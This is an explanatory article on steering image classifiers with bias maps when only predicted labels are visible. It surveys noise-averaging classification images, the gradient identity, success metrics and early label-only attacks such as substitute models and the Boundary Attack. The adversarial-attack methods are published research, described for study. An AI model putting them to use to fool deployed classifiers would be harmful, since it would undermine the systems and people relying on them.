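# Steering an image classifier with learned bias maps when only its predicted labels are visible

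## What the attacker can see, and how success is counted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "the digit 7". Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier return the wrong class while a person still recognises it at once. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many methods for making them rely on some knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, or at least of its confidence scores.

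An attacker can build a bias map using only the classifier's predicted labels. The attacker feeds the classifier many images of random noise, keeps the ones it assigns to a particular class, and averages them. (The name has nothing to do with the bias terms inside a neural network.) Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, blended such maps into pictures of handwritten digits to push a classifier toward a digit of their choice. Blending in more of the map works more often but is also easier to see, so the main question is how much visible change a given success rate requires. Researchers count success and measure change in several ways, so readers need to know which methods were used to interpret the results.

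### From pixels to a label

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that has been a standard test for classifiers since the 1990s. Each image is greyscale, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and is represented as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, running here from 0 for the black background to 1 for the whitest ink. Three other collections matter for this subject. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) introduced a drop-in replacement for MNIST, with the same image size and ten kinds of clothing and accessories. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

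Borji and Lin's digit classifier is a small neural network that labels 99.2% of MNIST's test images correctly. It passes the 784 numbers through two layers of small filters, which respond to local patterns such as edges, and then through layers that combine the results into ten numbers, one for each digit. These ten raw scores are the logits. They can take any size and either sign. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

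pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

where zᵢ is the logit for digit i. Suppose our 3 produces a logit of 6 for "3", 4 for "8", 3 for "5" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. Softmax then gives "3" a probability of about 83%, "8" about 11% and "5" about 4%, and the classifier reports the largest: "3". That single reported class, with no score, probability or ranking attached, is the hard label.

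What an attacker can do depends on how much of this chain they can observe. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, which for our image is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each number is how fast a chosen score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, so one calculation shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise the score. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, and each input with its answer is one query. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the answer includes logits or confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, in which the answer is only the final label. Decision-based attacks are also called "hard-label" or "label-only".

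Suppose the attacker darkens one pixel of the digit and the logit for "3" falls from 6 to 5.9, lowering the probability of "3" from 83.2% to 81.7%. An attacker who can read probabilities learns that darkening this pixel helps, and can estimate a rough gradient by repeating the test on other pixels, without access to the network's internals. An attacker who sees only labels gets "3" both before and after the change. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting objective as a step function. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps only at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted label changes, so small changes elsewhere give the attacker no information about which direction helps.

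Labels also don't reveal the scale of the logits. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out that multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves every label. If we double the logits of our 3, its probability goes from 83% to 98%, but the attacker sees the same label.

Labels alone can reveal a lot about a network. Ito and colleagues used them to reconstruct small networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Their attacker knows the network's layout and may submit any input at high numerical precision, which is more than most real services would allow, and the networks are tiny. Still, hiding the scores seems mainly to increase the number of queries an attack needs.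 In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) argued that label-only attackers are worth studying because labels, though less informative than probabilities, are more often available to attackers.

The attacker also cannot make up for the missing scores by querying every possible image. Papernot and colleagues note that an input with M components, each taking one of K values, has K to the power M possible versions. For a 28×28 image with 256 grey levels, that is about 10 to the power 1,888. Designing a label-only attack is therefore largely a matter of choosing which images to send. Some attackers use the returned labels to train a substitute model, while the bias-map attacker sends noise images and averages them.

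### What the attacker wants

Let f(x) be the classifier's label for image x, and let x′ be the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any label other than the original one, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns a class t that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(x′) = t. For our 3, any of nine labels counts as success in an untargeted attack, but only the label 8 counts if the attacker's target is 8. Both goals remain in use. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an untargeted attack, and *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses targeted attacks.

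An experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests how much harder it is to hit a chosen class. They started from 5,000 correctly classified pictures per dataset and paired each with a second picture. They noted whether each colour value in the first picture would have to rise or fall to approach the second, then moved all the values in those directions by equal amounts, checking 200 points along the way. When the second picture did not belong to the target class, the path reached that class in 21% of cases on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and 0.5% on ImageNet. When it did belong to the target class, the figures were 39%, 12% and 10%. The ImageNet test used a different network, so the number of classes may not explain the whole decline across datasets. The experiment also did not limit how visible the change could be. Still, it suggests that some information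 about the target class helps considerably, and a bias map is an attempt to get such information without any real pictures of that class.

The attacker also chooses whether to make a new pattern for every image. An attack on a single image uses its queries on that image, and the resulting pattern may not work on any other. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed pattern that changes the label of most images. They required the pattern to stay below a chosen size and to change the label on at least a chosen share of images. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, later built such a pattern using only hard labels. Universal patterns can be targeted or untargeted. Bias maps are targeted. Like universal patterns, they require queries only while they are being made, so an attacker who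 has a map for "8" can apply it to another thousand digits without further queries.

### Adding a pattern and blending it in

Universal perturbations and bias maps differ in how they enter the picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add: the altered image is x + v, where v is the pattern, and any pixel that goes outside the allowed range has to be cut back to it. Borji and Lin blend. The altered image is

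(1 − γ)x + γv

where the blending weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from the map. (They also print a general mixing formula in which γ is the share of the original picture, but their table of fooling rates puts it on the map.)

Unlike adding a map, blending one in fades the original image. In our 3, one ink pixel has the value 0.9 and one background pixel has the value 0. Adding 0.1 to both gives 1.0 and 0.1, so the difference between them is still 0.9. Blending in a map with the value 0.5 at both pixels gives 0.70 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5, a difference of 0.45. At γ = 0.8 the pixels become 0.58 and 0.40, a difference of 0.18. At γ = 1 no trace of the 3 is left, and the classifier is labelling only the map.

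The blend can be rewritten as x + γ(v − x), so the change to the image is γ(v − x), which depends on the image x. Because this perturbation varies between images even though the map v stays the same, a blended bias map is not, strictly speaking, a universal perturbation in the sense of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

When a classifier stops labeling an image as 3 after a heavy blend, the map may have pulled the image toward another class, or the 3 may just have become too faint. Requiring a particular target class removes only some of this ambiguity. Borji and Lin found that their network labels most pure noise as 8, so a badly faded digit might be labeled 8 even if the map for 8 contributed little. Blending in a featureless grey at the same weight would be a useful comparison.

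### Measuring the change

The attacker cares about perceptibility, which is how easily a person notices the change. Testing this on people is slow, so researchers mostly use distances between the pixel values of the original and altered images. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch on brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images.

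L2 and L∞ can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Brightening all 784 pixels of the digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. Turning a single black pixel in the corner fully white gives a distance of 1 by both measures. The brightening is therefore almost three times as large as the single-pixel change under L2 but a tenth as large under L∞, and neither distance determines which one a person would notice first.

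L2 distance also grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 on an MNIST digit, 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 39 on an ImageNet photograph at the common 224×224 size, so L2 figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues accounted for this by setting their limits relative to the typical norm of an image. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, they allowed an L∞ change of 10 and an L2 change of 2,000, each about 4% of the average for ImageNet images (about 250 and 50,000). They described the resulting changes as nearly imperceptible and supported this with example pictures.

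A blend changes the image by γ(v − x), so both distances are proportional to γ. This allows a rough comparison with additive attacks. An L∞ limit of 10 out of 255 is about 0.04 on our scale from 0 to 1. If a map has the value 0.5 over black background, as in the example above, a blend stays within that limit only up to a γ of about 0.08. At γ = 0.8, the background pixel changes by 0.4, ten times the limit.

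### Counting success

The fooling rate is the share of altered images on which the attack succeeds. For untargeted attacks, the definition is fairly settled. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the share of images whose predicted label changes. The baseline is the classifier's prediction on the unaltered image, even if that prediction was wrong, so an attack that does nothing scores zero.

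The two main conventions for counting success in targeted attacks differ in how they treat images that the classifier already puts in the target class. One counts every image, as in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), which reports the share of all adversarial examples that end up in the target class. The other removes the target class's images from both the count of successes and the total, as Weng and colleagues do.

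An attacker might want a classifier to label every digit in a test set as "8". If the set has 10,000 digits, 1,000 of each, and the classifier makes no mistakes, it already labels the 1,000 real 8s as "8" before the attacker changes any image. The fooling rate at that point is 10% (1,000 out of 10,000) if every image is counted, and 0% (0 out of 9,000) if the real 8s are left out.

There is also a hybrid. The formula in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) divides by all images but counts only those whose label changed to the target. Suppose now that a pattern turns 1,800 of the other 9,000 digits into "8" and leaves the real 8s alone:

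| How the rate is counted | No change made | 1,800 digits turned into "8" | Every image labelled "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 10% | 28% | 100% |
| Target class left out | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| All images in the total, only changed labels as successes | 0% | 18% | 90% |

Subtracting 0.1 from a success rate that counts every image, then dividing by 0.9, gives the rate for images that aren't 8s, as long as the real 8s keep their label. If the attack changes the label of some 8s, the result is too low.

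Real test sets may not be so evenly split. CIFAR-10's has exactly 1,000 images per class, according to Krizhevsky, one of its makers, but MNIST's classes are only roughly equal. The starting rate still averages 10% over all ten possible targets, because each image has exactly one label and the ten shares therefore add up to 100%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same average is 0.1%, and the choice of convention hardly matters.

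Whether the fooling rate includes images already in the target class matters for bias maps, which Borji and Lin tested mostly on collections with ten classes. Their table of fooling rates on MNIST starts at 0.1 for a blending weight of zero, so it counts every image, and a rate of 0.1 means the map had no effect. They left out images of the target class in a related experiment on CIFAR-10 in the same paper.

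Recent work on single images adds conditions for counting an attack as a success. Yuan and colleagues use only images that the classifier initially labels correctly, and the attack must reach the target class within a set L∞ distance and number of queries. Allowing a larger distance or more queries can raise the success rate even if the method is no better. Borji and Lin set no distance limit and instead report a success rate at each of eleven blending weights, so comparing their results with those of a later attack first requires deciding which weights produce images a viewer would accept.

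## Averaging noise to recover an observer's template, 1996 to 2015

Vision scientists studying people face much the same problem as an attacker who sees only labels. Someone who looks at a faint digit and answers "3" or "8" can't report how much each point of the picture contributed to the answer. Researchers therefore show the person many pictures covered in random noise, sort the noise by the answer and average each group. The result, called a classification image, estimates the observer's template, which is the pattern of light and dark that the observer looks for.

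Albert Ahumada brought the method into vision research in 1996, after using a similar one to study hearing in the 1970s. His observers did a vernier acuity task, judging whether two lines were aligned or slightly offset. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviewed the next fifteen years of work. By then the method was a common tool for studying vision, and researchers had applied it to spatial vision, visual search and the way people group the parts of a scene.

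### Sorting the noise by the answer

Suppose an observer has to tell a faint 3 from a faint 8. On each trial the experimenter adds fresh noise to every pixel of one of the two digits, shows the result and records the answer. Sometimes the noise brightens the places where an 8 has ink and a 3 does not, and the observer mistakes a 3 for an 8. A single mistake is weak evidence, because most of the noise in that picture did not affect the answer. Over thousands of trials the irrelevant noise averages out and the part that influenced the answers remains.

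Each trial falls into one of four cells, depending on which digit the experimenter showed and which one the observer named. Call the 3 signal 1 and the 8 signal 2, and write n̄¹² for the average noise over the trials with signal 1 and answer 2. The standard formula, which Borji and Lin also print, is

c = (n̄¹² + n̄²²) − (n̄¹¹ + n̄²¹)

The formula adds up averages rather than totals, so the rare mistakes count as much as the common correct answers. Mistakes deserve the extra weight. Take an observer who gives every pixel a fixed weight, has no preference for either answer and is right 75% of the time. To cause a mistake, the noise has to outweigh the digit itself, so it contains more of the template. With σ for the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, the averages are:

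| Digit shown | Answer | Share of trials | Average noise along the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.42σ towards 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 1.27σ towards 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 37.5% | 0.42σ towards 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 12.5% | 1.27σ towards 3 |

A simpler formula ignores which digit the experimenter showed. It takes the average noise over all trials with answer 2 and subtracts the average over all trials with answer 1:

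c = n̄*² − n̄*¹

Borji and Lin, following Murray, derive this version from the correlation between each pixel's noise and the observer's answer. If the noise has a mean of zero and the observer gives both answers equally often, the difference at each pixel is proportional to that correlation.

The simpler formula works only if the experimenter averages the noise without the digits. Most pictures that the observer calls "8" contain an 8, so the difference between averages of whole pictures would mainly show the two digits. In the four-cell formula, each digit appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the digits cancel even when whole pictures are averaged.

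An experimenter can also leave out the digits and show only noise. The experimenter can then sort the trials only by the observer's answer, so the simpler formula is the natural choice. Borji and Lin's bias maps come from such trials, with a neural network as the observer.

### The same average for a neuron

Physiologists use the same procedure on single neurons, with a spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron fires) in place of the answer. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, showed cells from macaque monkey retinas a flickering coloured checkerboard in which every square took a new random brightness at each step. He then averaged the stretches of checkerboard that came just before a spike to get the spike-triggered average. For one cell, the average pattern 45 milliseconds before a spike was a bright spot with a faint darker ring around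 it. What the screen showed more than about 200 milliseconds before a spike made no difference.

Chichilnisky also gives a short proof that averaging recovers the right pattern. He assumes that the cell's firing rate depends only on w·s, the sum of the stimulus s weighted by the cell's weights w. The rate may depend on that sum in almost any way, for instance with a threshold below which the cell stays silent. He pairs each stimulus s with its mirror image s* across the line through w. Both have the same weighted sum, so they produce the same firing rate. If both are equally likely to appear, they count equally in the average, and s + s* lies along w because their components perpendicular to w cancel. Since this holds for every pair, the whole average lies along w.

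The proof requires noise in which any two stimuli of equal length are equally likely. Gaussian noise, whose values follow the bell curve, has this symmetry if every pixel has the same spread. No other noise with independent pixels has it.

### Why labels are enough to find a gradient

Gaussian noise also allows a more general result, which holds for any classifier, linear or not. Let each pixel of a noise image x vary independently with variance σ² around the corresponding pixel of a mean image μ. Let p_k(μ) be the probability that noise centred on μ gets the label k, and let m_k be the average of the noise images that get that label. Then

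m_k − μ = σ² ∇log p_k(μ)

The gradient of log p_k on the right-hand side is the direction in which moving the centre of the noise raises the probability of label k fastest. The left-hand side contains only averages of labelled noise.

The derivation takes three steps. First, p_k(μ) is the integral of the Gaussian density g(x − μ) over all images x that the classifier labels k:

p_k(μ) = ∫ g(x − μ) dx, over all x with f(x) = k

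Second, moving μ changes the density but not the labels, and the derivative of a Gaussian density with respect to its centre is the density times (x − μ)/σ². So

∇p_k(μ) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − μ) g(x − μ) dx, over the same x

Third, the integral on the right is p_k(μ) times the average of x − μ among the images labelled k, or p_k(μ)(m_k − μ). Dividing both sides by p_k(μ) and multiplying by σ² gives the result.

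A small change to a single image rarely changes its label, but with noise added, some of the images land on each side of the decision boundary. The share that lands on the "8" side changes smoothly as the centre of the noise moves, so it has a useful gradient even though the individual labels do not. With two possible answers, subtracting the average for answer 2 from the average for answer 1 gives σ²∇log(p₁/p₂), the direction that raises the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 fastest.

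However, the gradient applies at the centre of the noise, which in a noise-only experiment is usually a uniform grey, while an attacker wants to change an actual handwritten 3. The pixels that most easily make the classifier label grey noise "8" may matter much less on a picture that already has strokes, and the average can't show whether this is so. Later label-only attacks deal with this by estimating gradients at points on the decision boundary near the picture to be altered.

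### How many trials it takes

The number of trials is easiest to work out for a linear observer. Such an observer has a template w, taken here to have length 1, and answers "8" when w·(x − μ) is positive and "3" otherwise. It gives each answer to half of the noise images. Along w, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the upper half of the curve averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Perpendicular to w, the noise is unrelated to the answer and averages to zero. The images labelled "8" therefore average μ + 0.8σw, and those labelled "3" average μ − 0.8σw. The difference between these averages points exactly along the template and has a length of about 1.6σ.

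With a finite number of trials N, some random noise is left over. Each average uses N/2 images, so its error at each pixel is σ√(2/N), and the error of the difference is 2σ/√N. Over d pixels these errors add up to a total length of about 2σ√(d/N). Setting that equal to the signal's 1.6σ (more exactly, σ√(8/π)) gives

N = πd/2

At that point the estimate is half signal and half noise in terms of squared length, and its correlation with the true template is about 0.71. In general the correlation is roughly 1/√(1 + πd/2N), so a clean picture of the template takes several times more trials:

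| Image | Values per image | Trials until signal equals error | Trials for a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, greyscale (MNIST) | 784 | 1,230 | 11,400 |
| 32×32, colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 4,830 | 44,700 |
| 128×128, greyscale | 16,384 | 25,700 | 238,000 |
| 224×224, colour (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 236,000 | 2.2 million |

A person who answers every two seconds would finish the 1,230 trials in about 40 minutes, but would need about 130 hours for the 236,000. Needing that many trials seriously limits human experiments, but only mildly limits an attacker with free access to a classifier.

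These figures are for favourable conditions. People are inconsistent, and the number of trials needed doubles if random variation inside the observer affects the answer as much as the noise in the image does. It also rises when one answer is rare. On a 28×28 image, a linear observer who answers "8" to a tenth of the noise images needs about 2,300 trials rather than 1,230, and one who answers "8" to a hundredth needs about 10,900. This matters for classifiers with many classes, which may hardly ever give some of their labels to noise.

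Adding faint digits to the noise also increases the number of trials needed. For the observer in the earlier example, who was right 75% of the time, signal equals error after about 1,460 trials with the four-cell formula and about 1,940 with the simpler one.

Even a perfect estimate of the template is faint. If the template is spread evenly over 784 pixels and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on our scale from 0 to 1, the two averages differ by less than 0.006 at each pixel. This difference looks like plain grey on a screen, so an experimenter has to stretch the contrast many times to see the template.

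### When the average misleads

Pixels can't go below black or above white, so experimenters either keep Gaussian noise narrow, cut off its extremes or use a different kind of noise. With non-Gaussian noise, the average may not point along the template even for a linear observer. For example, if the noise in two pixels is uniform between −1 and 1 and an observer gives the second pixel three times the weight of the first, the averages for the two answers differ 4.3 times as much at the second pixel as at the first. The distortion is smaller when the observer spreads its weight over many pixels rather than a handful, because a weighted sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian even if the values themselves aren't.

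Correlated noise causes a different error. If neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together, a pixel that the observer ignores will still show up in the average when its neighbour matters. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes m_k − μ = Σ∇log p_k(μ), so the average is a smeared version of the gradient. Experimenters can undo the smearing by multiplying m_k − μ by the inverse of Σ. Borji and Lin point out that this correction amounts to an ordinary least-squares regression of the responses on the stimuli.

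Nonlinear observers are harder to characterize. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) shows that the average fails completely for a neuron that responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. It would also fail for a person who answered "yes" whenever a patch in the middle of the screen was either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The bright and dark patches would cancel, and the classification image would be blank even though every answer depended on the patch. The Gaussian identity still holds, but the gradient at grey is zero.

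If a neuron responds to several patterns, the average is a mixture of them and may match none. Schwartz and colleagues describe a companion method, spike-triggered covariance, that searches for directions in which the stimuli before a spike vary more or less than stimuli in general. It can recover the pattern in the "brighter or darker" case and separate several patterns, but it depends more strictly on the noise being Gaussian.

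People respond nonlinearly even on Ahumada's simple line task. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada reanalyzed earlier data on aligned and offset lines to test whether any linear template could explain the answers. They rejected even the best linear model fitted to each observer separately. The first nonlinearity they considered was uncertainty about position. An observer who is unsure where the lines will appear has to check several places, and averaging the noise then blurs those places together.

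The remedies Murray covers include second-order kernels, which assign a weight to every pair of pixels as well as to each pixel. A 28×28 image has about 308,000 such pairs, counting each pixel paired with itself, so estimating the weights takes far more data than estimating the average does.

### Noise that already looks like a scene

In *Visual Noise from Natural Scene Statistics Reveals Human Scene Category Representations*, Greene, Botros and colleagues (2014) wanted to picture what people have in mind when they think of a street. They objected to ordinary pixel noise for several reasons. Even a moderately sized image has tens of thousands of pixels and would require hundreds of thousands of trials, which agrees with the table above. Pixel noise also looks so unlike a real scene that people may approach the task differently. Finally, a classification image shows the observer's boundary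 between categories, not what a typical member of a category looks like. This last objection fits the gradient formula. A template for telling a 3 from an 8 mostly shows the strokes that differ, because the shared strokes do little to change the odds.

Greene and colleagues built their noise from photographs. They took 4,200 pictures of streets, forests and mountains, shrank them to 128×128 pixels in greyscale and described each one as a sum of 1,328 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of various sizes and orientations. They kept the 900 combinations of wavelets that varied most across the photographs. Setting the weights of these combinations at random produces a picture with smooth regions and extended edges, much like an out-of-focus landscape. By the rule N = πd/2, going from 16,384 pixels to 900 weights would cut the trials needed for a simple average from about 25,700 to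 about 1,400.

The researchers used a genetic algorithm instead of a simple average. On each trial, an observer saw two noise images and chose the one more like the target. After about 250 choices among 100 images, the algorithm produced the next 100. It copied images in proportion to how often the observer had chosen them, mixed the components of some pairs, made small random changes to others and replaced some with new noise. The final picture is the result of a search, so the Gaussian identity does not apply to it.

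In the first experiment the target was a photograph on the screen, so the researchers could check the result. Eleven people took part, including two of the paper's authors, and five people worked on each of three photographs. After five rounds, or about an hour, four of the five observers for the street photograph and four of the five for the mountain had produced an image closer to the photograph than 95% of random noise images. For each of the three photographs, the average of the five observers' images was closer to it than 99% of random ones. This test is harder than it would be with pixel noise, because 5% of the random images in the street experiment already had a correlation of 0.68 or more with the photograph.

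In the second experiment, observers saw the word "street" instead of a photograph, imagined the view from behind a steering wheel and stopped when satisfied, after 853 to 1,801 choices. The analysis covers five people, again including two of the authors. Greene and colleagues compared each final image with about 20,000 photographs of streets. Three of the five images had a closer match among the photographs than 99% of random noise images did. Another did better than 70% of the random images, and the last did better than only 3%, so the method clearly failed for at least one person.

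The researchers then tested whether the images predicted perception. They flashed street photographs briefly, mixed with scrambled versions, and asked the same observers to spot the real streets. Observers did much better on the 20 photographs most like their own image than on the 20 least like it. Among the four whose accuracy the researchers could analyse, the average sensitivity score was 4.25 for the similar photographs and 2.11 for the dissimilar ones. All five observers were also faster on the similar photographs, by 8.5% on average.

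The typicality of the photographs could also explain that result. The observers' images resembled the average of the 20,000 street photographs, with a mean correlation of 0.58, and people recognise typical scenes more easily than unusual ones. The photographs most like an observer's image may therefore have been the most typical streets. Testing each observer on photographs matched to someone else's image would help separate a personal template from a general preference for typical streets.

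### Templates from imagined objects, used as classifiers

Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2015), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, kept the averaging but drew the noise in a feature space. Features are numbers that computer vision systems often use to describe an image's edges, shapes or colours rather than its single pixels. The researchers drew 150,000 random points from a Gaussian distribution in this space and used a program to turn each one into a picture. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then said whether they could see, for example, a car. They earned 10 cents per 100 pictures, so labelling the whole set once for one object cost about $150. The researchers also included a few easy pictures to check that workers were paying attention, and left those pictures out of the final template.

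The template is again computed with the simpler formula, this time in feature space, as the average of the points that workers took for a car minus the average of the points they took for noise. Since the noise is Gaussian, this difference is the gradient of the log odds of the answer "car" at the centre of the feature space. The observer here is the worker and the picture-making program together.

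The average of the pictures that workers picked out as cars showed a blurry vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky, although none of the pictures contained a car. The template for a television was roughly rectangular, and the one for a fire hydrant was red with an arm on each side. For sports balls, the researchers split the answers by country. The template from workers in India showed a reddish ball, and the one from workers in the United States showed an orange or brown ball. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from cricket in India and basketball and American football in the United States.

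In a more demanding test, the researchers used the templates to find objects in real photographs. They ranked photographs from PASCAL VOC 2011, a standard collection, by how well their features matched each template. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 when every photograph containing the object ranks above every photograph without it. They also trained an ordinary linear classifier, a support vector machine, on one or five photographs of each object and all the photographs without it. They then trained a second version whose weights were constrained to stay within about 30 degrees of the human template.

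| Classifier built from | Car | Person | Television | Fire hydrant | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 7.3 | 32.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Template alone | 27.5 | 65.6 | 23.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One photo | 11.6 | 55.2 | 38.6 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| One photo and template | 29.0 | 69.3 | 43.1 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Five photos | 37.8 | 70.1 | 66.7 | 50.1 | 38.1 |
| Five photos and template | 43.5 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 38.7 |

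For cars, people and fire hydrants, templates built from observers' answers to pure noise performed better than classifiers trained on one real photograph. The bottle template barely beat chance, partly because it favoured blue objects. The hydrant template similarly favoured people in red clothes. Against classifiers trained on five photographs, the templates lost most of their advantage, and for hydrants all of it.

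The features in this table came from a neural network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so the templates were not built from noise alone. Vondrick and colleagues respond that the network had not seen fire hydrants in training, and that the method also worked with an older, hand-designed set of features based on the directions of edges. With those features, the templates scored 45.5 for people, 15.9 for bottles and 27.0 for televisions, all well above chance, but only 0.8 for hydrants.

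The researchers also trained car classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, which usually hurts accuracy. When they trained on Caltech 101 and tested on PASCAL, keeping the weights close to the human template sometimes raised average precision by more than five points. When they trained on PASCAL and tested on Caltech 101, it helped only if there were few training photographs.

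## The first label-only attacks and universal patterns, 2016 to 2018

Before anyone used bias maps as an attack, researchers had shown that an attacker can fool a classifier using only its predicted labels, and that a single fixed pattern can fool it on most images. The two results mostly came from separate lines of work. The label-only attacks usually started again for every image, and the fixed patterns usually required access to the classifier's gradients or probabilities. The query counts from this period are now mainly of historical interest, because by 2026 researchers were designing untargeted attacks to use fewer than 100 queries, as in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*.

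### Training a copy of the classifier

Papernot and colleagues could not compute the classifier's gradients, so they trained a second network, called a substitute, to imitate it. The attacker has full access to the substitute and can use its gradients to alter pictures so that they fool it. These pictures often fool the original classifier too.

The attacker starts with a small set of pictures, such as ten examples of each digit, and trains the substitute on the labels the classifier gives them. The attacker then works out how each pixel affects the substitute's score for the assigned label, and shifts the pixel up or down by 0.1, depending on that effect. This makes a new picture from each old one, changed in a way that is likely to affect the classifier's output. The attacker has the classifier label the new pictures, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each round doubles the collection,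 so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400.

The researchers tested this on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them automatically. One substitute, which started from 150 MNIST images, labelled 81% of test digits correctly. Another, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, labelled 67% correctly. The researchers then moved each pixel by 0.3 in the direction that most increased the substitute's error. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84% of the digits altered using the first substitute and 79% of those altered using the second. With simpler substitutes trained on only 800 queries, a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96% of the altered digits and one hosted by Google mislabelled 89%. The three classifiers mislabelled 5% to 8% of unaltered digits.

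These rates count any wrong label as a success, and the changes were large. A shift of 0.3 is more than seven times the L∞ limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for nearly imperceptible changes to photographs, although people could still read the digits. The wrong labels also followed a pattern. At a shift of 0.25, MetaMind's classifier labelled 89% of the altered 3s as "8", and at larger shifts it labelled most digits as "4" or "8". Borji and Lin's network also labels most pure noise as "8", so some digits may be easier targets.

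Papernot and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise as queries, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise doesn't look like digits. This doesn't rule out using noise to learn bias maps, because averaging noise only estimates a gradient at the centre of the noise, whereas a substitute has to match the classifier around real digits.

Training the classifier on altered digits largely stopped the attack. When the researchers trained their own classifier on altered digits with shifts of 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.3% of digits at the same shift and 10% at a shift of 0.4. When they trained it with shifts of 0.15 instead, the attack still succeeded on 39% of digits at a shift of 0.3.

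### Walking along the decision boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that substitutes worked on simple datasets such as MNIST, but that nobody had yet shown the approach scaled to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Their Boundary Attack needs no substitute. To make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a Dalmatian, the attacker starts with a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually makes it more like the cat photograph while the classifier still labels it a Dalmatian.

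Each step begins with a random sideways move that keeps the picture at the same distance from the cat. If the label is still "Dalmatian", the attacker moves the picture slightly towards the cat and checks again. If either move loses the label, the attacker goes back to the previous picture. The attacker also adjusts the length of the moves. Near a flat stretch of the decision boundary, about half of all random sideways moves should keep the label. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much for moves of that length, so the attacker shortens them. In an untargeted attack, the starting picture can be random noise.

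Every picture the attacker keeps already has the desired label, so the attack succeeds from the start and more queries only make the change smaller. In the cat example, no trace of the Dalmatian remained after about 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to reach the smallest change it could find. By comparison, Carlini & Wagner, a strong white-box attack, used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations.

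The Boundary Attack's final changes were not much larger than those of the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack. On MNIST, with the next digit up as the target, the typical change per pixel (the root of the median squared change) was about 0.08 for the Boundary Attack and 0.07 for Carlini & Wagner. Blending a uniform grey of 0.5 into a purely black-and-white digit at a weight of only 0.16 also changes each pixel by 0.08. These figures give a rough standard for bias maps, although the Boundary Attack, unlike a bias map, makes a new change for every image.

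Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top name returned. They found altered pictures that produced a wrong name or none. Most needed larger changes than the attacks on the ImageNet networks did, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

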